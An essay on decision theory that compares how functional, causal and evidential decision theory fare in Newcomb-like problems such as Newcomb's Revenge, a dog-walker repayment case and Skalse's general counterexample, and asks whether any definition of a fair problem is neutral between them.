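Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including followers of FDT, because the demon's prediction was about their choice in the original Newcomb's problem. If her prediction is right, people who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this is no more far-fetched or unfair than Newcomb's problem. The demon in Newcomb's problem gives a million dollars to people she believes to be one-boxers, while this demon gives it to people she believes to be two-boxers.

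The 2017 definition already excludes Newcomb's Revenge, because what the agent gets depends on how she would behave in another problem. Yudkowsky and Soares even give a mind reader who pays people for being Newcomb two-boxers as an example of unfairness. So the case doesn't refute their claim, but it raises the question of why anyone should define fairness that way.

One reason is that FDT's followers can adapt to a predictor who rewards a choice in the problem they are facing. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box if and only if he expects the agent to take both boxes in this very problem. Followers of all three theories then take both, and each leaves with $1,001,000. FDT does not always recommend taking one box. Its followers lose money in Newcomb's Revenge only because the demon asked about a situation in which one-boxing seemed to pay.

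David Lewis made a similar point about EDT in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He tried to imagine a predictor who richly rewards whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard, and concluded that the story contradicts itself. Once the predictor convincingly announces that he rewards a certain choice, making that choice becomes good news, so it is no longer irrational by that standard. The same reasoning applies to FDT if the predictor works by modelling the agent's procedure, but not to CDT, whose followers still take both boxes after hearing that the predictor rewards people who take one.

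So there is a principled difference between the two demons, but it depends on where one problem ends and another begins. When both boxes are transparent, an agent who finds box B empty is penalized for what she would have done if she had found it full. If finding it empty and finding it full are separate problems, the predictor is as unfair as the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. The draft that Schwarz quotes refers to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand", which suggests that they are one problem. But it gives no rule for how much can vary within a single dilemma.

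A natural rule is that everything that could follow from one starting point belongs to one problem. This would fit Demski's demand that every problem come with a way of putting agents into it. But the rule also allows a problem in which a coin toss decides whether the agent faces Newcomb's problem (heads) or its supposedly unfair relative, Newcomb's Revenge (tails). If the predictions are always right, a Newcomb one-boxer can expect ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000, or $500,500, while a Newcomb two-boxer can expect ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $1,001,000, or $501,000. An FDT agent who knows about the coin will therefore two-box on heads and do exactly as well as a CDT agent.

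This helps FDT's record, because its followers now lose nothing. It also means that FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only to people who think they are more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than someone who will punish them for one-boxing.

### The mirror image

Bentham's Bulldog used a version of Newcomb's Revenge against FDT in June 2026, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answered it in July. The reply assumes that the demon predicts by simulating the agent in what looks like Newcomb's problem. If the simulated agent knows the full set-up, she realises that two-boxing will fill the real agent's box, so she two-boxes and the real agent collects $1,001,000. To make FDT lose, the demon has to deceive the simulated agent into thinking she is in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

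This doesn't fully answer Schwarz's case, because he never says that the demon runs a simulation. The demon might have read a blog post in which the agent explains why she would one-box. Nobody would then have been deceived, and the agent would still leave with $1,000. One commenter also pointed out that a simulation is not much use for predicting how someone would behave in Newcomb's problem if the simulated person knows that the simulation may have another purpose.

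The rest of the reply doesn't depend on deception. For every problem like Newcomb's Revenge, there is a mirror image that favours FDT. In "Newcomb's Apology", a predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent would one-box in Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes again, but now the people who would have one-boxed get the million. Predictors who pay the followers of a particular theory also come in matching pairs:

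| Problem | FDT follower gets | CDT follower gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A predictor pays followers of CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A predictor pays followers of FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes weighting each problem and adding up each theory's winnings. If mirror-image problems have equal weight, Revenge cancels Apology and the two kinds of favouritism cancel each other. That leaves only Newcomb's problem, which FDT wins.

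That a problem has a mirror image is a poor reason to give the two equal weight. For every burglar who takes money from a house, one can imagine another who breaks in and leaves some, but nobody thinks the two are equally common. The reply needs evidence about which kinds of predictor people meet, or at least a reason to think no such evidence is possible.

Fortunately for FDT, it doesn't need the weights to be equal. Let n, r and a be the weights of Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. FDT's total lead over CDT across the three is:

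n × $999,000 + (a − r) × $1,000,000

FDT therefore stays ahead unless Revenge is more common than Apology by a margin almost as large as the frequency of Newcomb's problem. If all three are equally common, FDT leads easily. If Apology never happens and the other two are equally common, CDT leads by $1,000 on each pair. Schwarz says that we can't tell which disposition would serve us better, but he compares only Newcomb's problem with Revenge and leaves out Apology, which would tip the comparison in FDT's favor.

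Ordinary life contains rough equivalents of both Newcomb's Apology and Newcomb's Revenge. As in the Apology, an employer who sees that someone is honest about small sums might give her a well-paid job in which nobody tests her honesty again. As in the Revenge, a ruthless firm might look for people who grab whatever they can. Employers who reward honesty seem likely to be more common, but this is a guess about the world, not a conclusion from symmetry.

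The stakes matter as well as the frequencies. The discussion below the post describes a "Mini Newcomb", with $1 and $1,000 in place of the usual amounts, and a "Bloody Revenge", with $1,000,000 and $1,000,000,000. What an agent gets in Bloody Revenge depends on what she would do in Mini Newcomb. If she would one-box in Mini Newcomb, she gains $999 if she is facing that problem but loses $1,000,000,000 if she is facing Bloody Revenge. An FDT agent who thinks both are possible should therefore two-box in Mini Newcomb unless Bloody Revenge is about a million times less likely than Mini Newcomb.

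The comment that describes this pair uses it to argue for excluding such links, since otherwise no one could say what FDT recommends in a problem without listing every other problem that might be linked to it. Another reader asked why anyone should care about a theory's success under that restriction. An AI system might face people who simulate it for many purposes, and it couldn't safely assume it knew how common each purpose was. The restriction makes theories easier to compare on paper, but it leaves out information that an agent following FDT would need before choosing.

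Another difficulty is that the reply's list of permitted problems allows perfect simulations and lets the agent be unsure whether she is one. A commenter observed that CDT then recommends one-boxing too. This is Neal's argument again, and it likewise assumes that the agent cares about the real person. If she does, FDT loses its advantage over CDT in Newcomb's problem, within a class of problems chosen to show that advantage.

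### Nine dollars from the dog walker

In a comment on Schwarz's 2018 post, someone called D described a case without demons, which Schwarz then restated more clearly. Fred walks Alice's dog, and on Monday she pays him $20. On Friday she asks him to give back $9. She can't make him do it, but she convinces him of the following story. On Monday she had just read the FDT paper, and she worked out that under FDT, someone in Fred's position should return the $9 on Friday. This amused her so much that she paid him $20. If FDT had implied that he should keep the money, she would have paid him only $10.

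If Fred follows CDT, he keeps the $20, since nothing he does now will change what happened on Monday. EDT gives the same advice, because he already knows how much Alice paid him. But if he follows FDT, he reasons that Alice would have paid him only $10 if FDT recommended keeping the money. Returning the $9 leaves him with $11, so he returns it, while a follower of CDT ends up with $20.

The margin is small, so Fred can keep his wages under FDT unless he is confident that Alice's conclusion depends on the output of his procedure. Let s be the probability that it does. If the procedure returns "keep", his expected payoff is $20 − $10 × s, which is less than $11 only if s is above 0.9. If he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Alice misread the paper and would have reached the same conclusion anyway, he can keep his wages.

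D chose the details to remove what makes one-boxing attractive in other stories. In Newcomb's problem, people who aren't too greedy get a huge gift, and D suspected that readers had learned from children's books to approve of that. Fred, by contrast, has earned his $20 and already has it in his wallet.

Alice never examined Fred, and she would have paid the same $20 to a follower of any theory. Anyone who keeps all the money has $20, and anyone who returns $9 has $11. Fred's beliefs are also accurate. The case therefore seems to satisfy the informal definition of a fair problem, and FDT loses in it. Schwarz's procreation problem also satisfies the definition, because the father never examined his son either.

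Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated cases like this in a footnote. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent called Carl might win. They consider this unfair to Fiona, and think one should compare her result with Carl's in a game built around a copy of Carl. They admit they don't know a principled way to convert one game into the other.

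Alice's problem is easily made fair by having her work out what the dog walker's own theory recommends. She then pays a CDT follower $10 on Monday and an FDT follower $20, of which she gets $9 back, so the FDT follower ends up with $11 and the CDT follower with $10. Heighn's Procreation\* makes a similar correction by giving each son a father who shares his theory.

The correction is reasonable if the aim is to compare theories, since Alice's joke targets one of them. It helps Fred less, because he doesn't work for the corrected Alice. He wants to know what to do with $9 he could keep, and learning that CDT followers would do worse with a different employer doesn't answer that. The footnote also shows that the definition in the main text is incomplete. It excludes Fiona's game because the game is judged "intuitively" unfair, not because of anything about the agent's beliefs or how the outcome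 depends on her behaviour.

### A problem for every theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method for constructing this kind of case for any decision theory, here called XDT. An agent can take either of two boxes, but not both. A transparent box holds $1,000. The person who set up the problem left the other, opaque box empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

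If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits both, the opaque box is empty, so a theory that insists on the transparent box does at least as well as XDT and sometimes better. So if this problem is fair, no theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem.

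As in the dog-walking case, nobody needs to know which theory the agent follows or even predict her choice, because it is enough to work out what XDT permits. Skalse considers several ways to resist the conclusion. One is to call the problem unfair, but that requires a principle, and it isn't obvious what it would be. Another is to say that XDT gave the right advice anyway, because its followers would have got nothing if it had recommended the opaque box. But a follower of another theory is surely right to take the opaque box when it holds $2,000, so what is rational in front of the same two boxes would depend on which theory a person already follows.

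A more promising reply is that the two people face different problems because, although they see the same boxes, they have different beliefs if they know which theories they follow. Someone who knows that she follows XDT is certain that she will get nothing from the opaque box if she takes it in accordance with her theory. Someone who follows another theory has no such belief. Skalse thinks this reply might work, but points out that it also threatens the usual comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT follower and a CDT follower who know their own theories can each predict their own choice and infer from it what is in the opaque box. Their beliefs about the box differ, so by this standard they face different problems, and it makes no sense to ask which of them did better.

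Saving FDT that way would also remove the evidence that it does better than CDT. Defenders who want to keep that evidence have to argue that Skalse's problem is unfair because it is built around one theory's recommendations.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers argued about whether Newcomb's problem is a fair test decades before FDT. One-boxers foreseeably end up richer, so they can ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978, and Lewis in 1981, that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it is no surprise that irrational people end up with more money.

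J. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants. Chloe, who follows CDT, says that Erica, who follows EDT, would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes. Erica agrees, and asks why Chloe isn't rich. Chloe answers that the comparison isn't fair, because Erica had more money in front of her.

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops this answer by distinguishing between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. An heiress who burns a tenth of her fortune may still be richer than a thrifty neighbour, but not because she made better financial decisions. Likewise, a one-boxer with a full box takes $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while a two-boxer with an empty box takes all of the $1,000 available.

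The comparison with the heiress persuades only someone who already thinks the full box was luck. An FDT agent will say that whether the box was full depended on her own procedure, so this is the same disagreement as before, now about "opportunity" instead of "dilemma at hand". Bales, in *Richness and rationality*, concludes that the argument from riches leaves the two sides deadlocked, as Lewis and Terry Horgan also did.

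Wells tries to break the deadlock with a new problem in which EDT's followers are supposed to end up poorer than CDT's even though both have the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* that the example might describe any of four problems, and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each.

Ahmed also argues that excusing CDT by appealing to opportunities has a consequence many philosophers would reject. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of his own accord, but a hidden observer was ready to make him do it if he had been about to choose otherwise. Many philosophers think this person had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed shows that one can treat such cases as Newcomb problems, and concludes that anyone who excuses CDT in this way has to say that the person did have such an opportunity.

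The argument changes when an FDT follower also plays. Chloe reminds Erica of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. EDT recommends taking both boxes in that game, so an FDT follower who left the $1,000 behind could ask Erica why she isn't rich. Erica might answer that the FDT follower had more money in front of her, but then she can hardly reject the same answer from Chloe.

Fred's case has the form Wells was looking for, but in it FDT does worse. On Friday every dog walker has $20 and the same two options, whichever theory he follows. The FDT follower is the only one who ends up with $11, and he can't explain this by saying the others had more money available.

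Bentham's Bulldog argues that EDT might win if theories are judged by their followers' average wealth, because EDT's followers avoid smoking in the smoking lesion problem and non-smokers are healthier. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, smoking is worth $1,000, avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and people get cancer 99% of the time with the lesion and 1% without it. If everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, smokers average $11,000 and non-smokers $990,000. But EDT's followers have the lesion as often as anyone else, and they abstain whether or not they have it. They therefore get cancer as often as CDT's followers, who smoke, and average $1,000 less.

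### Whether any definition is neutral

Schwarz complained in his referee report that FDT's supporters have no independent standard of fairness. If fairness requires the outcome to depend on the agent's behaviour in the evidential sense, EDT will often do best. If it requires the outcome to depend only on what she can causally control, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* likewise said that the predictor punishes people for picking the most useful option, since usefulness is a causal notion. MacAskill makes the same objection about expected utility: each theory defines it differently, so each recommends the option with the highest expected utility by its own definition.

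James, the commenter who compared thought experiments to programmers' unit tests, proposed a standard that looks more neutral. He treats a decision theory as a program that takes a problem and returns a strategy, and a problem as a program that takes a strategy and returns a score. A theory passes if its strategy gets the highest possible score, regardless of where the strategy came from. James claimed that only FDT passes every test. But a program for Fred's case would give "keep" a score of 20 and "return" a score of 11, and FDT would fail. Schwarz answered that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

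The cases divide as follows:

| Problem | Do followers of every theory find the same options? | Does the payoff depend only on what the agent would do in this problem? | Does the set-up avoid relying on a particular theory? | Who gets more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes, according to FDT | Yes | FDT |
| Newcomb's Revenge | No | No | Yes | CDT |
| Newcomb's Apology | No | No | Yes | FDT |
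| Fred and Alice | Yes | Yes | No | CDT |
| Schwarz's procreation problem | Yes | Yes | No | CDT |
| Skalse's problem, built on FDT | Yes | Yes | No | CDT |

A supporter of CDT will want fair problems to offer everyone the same options. By that standard, FDT loses three of these cases and wins none, although CDT would lose the version of Skalse's problem built on CDT. A supporter of FDT will want the payoff to depend only on behaviour in the problem itself, and to exclude set-ups that rely on a particular theory. That leaves only Newcomb's problem, which FDT wins.

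Combining all of these requirements to get a neutral definition of fairness seems to exclude the problems on which FDT and CDT disagree. The two theories disagree only when something besides the agent's own act depends on her procedure. If that thing responds to whichever procedure the agent has, as a good predictor does, then followers of different theories face different options. If it follows one fixed procedure no matter who is choosing, as Alice does when she consults the FDT paper, then the set-up relies on a particular theory.

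Neither side's definition is arbitrary. It makes sense to ask both how well people use the options they have and how well they do when others can foresee their choices. But answering one question can't show that the other was the wrong one to ask.

### Counting real situations instead

One could avoid defining fairness by weighting each kind of problem by how often people face it. A government that tortures believers in FDT would then count for very little, because no such government exists. A commenter on Schwarz's 2022 post took this approach, citing Soares's view that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere. People constantly judge each other's characters to decide whom to trust, and trustworthy people get the benefits of being trusted, while demons who punish trustworthiness are "(thankfully) rare."

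Schwarz agreed that Newcomb-like problems may be common if people care only about money, pleasure or time in prison. But real people also care about each other, about their integrity and reputation, and about punishing unfair offers. Someone who cares about keeping her word has a causal reason to keep it. Reputation gives even a selfish person a reason to be honest if she will meet the same people again. So most everyday examples of trust don't distinguish FDT from CDT. An example that does must involve selfish people who make a single hidden choice after someone has accurately predicted it.

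Even some of those may not help FDT. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argued that a human driver in Parfit's hitchhiker reads the hitchhiker's face and doesn't run anything like the hitchhiker's decision procedure. If so, FDT recommends that the hitchhiker keep his money, for the same reason that it recommends two-boxing against a predictor who knows only an agent's nationality. Counting everyday predictions as Newcomb problems more loosely therefore makes it less clear that FDT recommends one-boxing in them.

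Copies are a better source of real examples than predictors. In November 2022, D described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that control it by majority vote, a design engineers use so that a fault in one can't bring the plane down. Schwarz adapted the case to three pilots who have the same information and vote on whether to continue or divert to the nearest airport. If cosmic rays have damaged one of them, diverting is best.

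Each pilot can reason that her vote matters only if the other two disagree, in which case one of them is probably damaged and the plane should divert. CDT therefore seems to tell every pilot to vote to divert, so the plane never reaches its destination even when all three are healthy. A pilot who expects the others to reason as she does would vote to continue. Schwarz called this perplexing and conceded that it seems to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up. He suggested having each autopilot decide as if the others weren't there, which would get the plane to its destination without FDT.

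This is probably the most useful kind of evidence for FDT's supporters, because nobody in the case rewards or punishes agents for the theory they follow. It also suggests that FDT will look better in a world with many copies of the same software than in a world of humans.

Frequencies can replace the part of a fairness definition that selects the problems, but the definition must still say how to score the results. Suppose a survey found that hitchhikers who would pay their drivers get home far more often than those who wouldn't. FDT's supporters would count the rescue in favour of paying. A supporter of CDT could accept these figures and agree with MacAskill's Global CDT that it is better to be someone who pays, but still say that a hitchhiker who has reached the city gains nothing by handing over $1,000.
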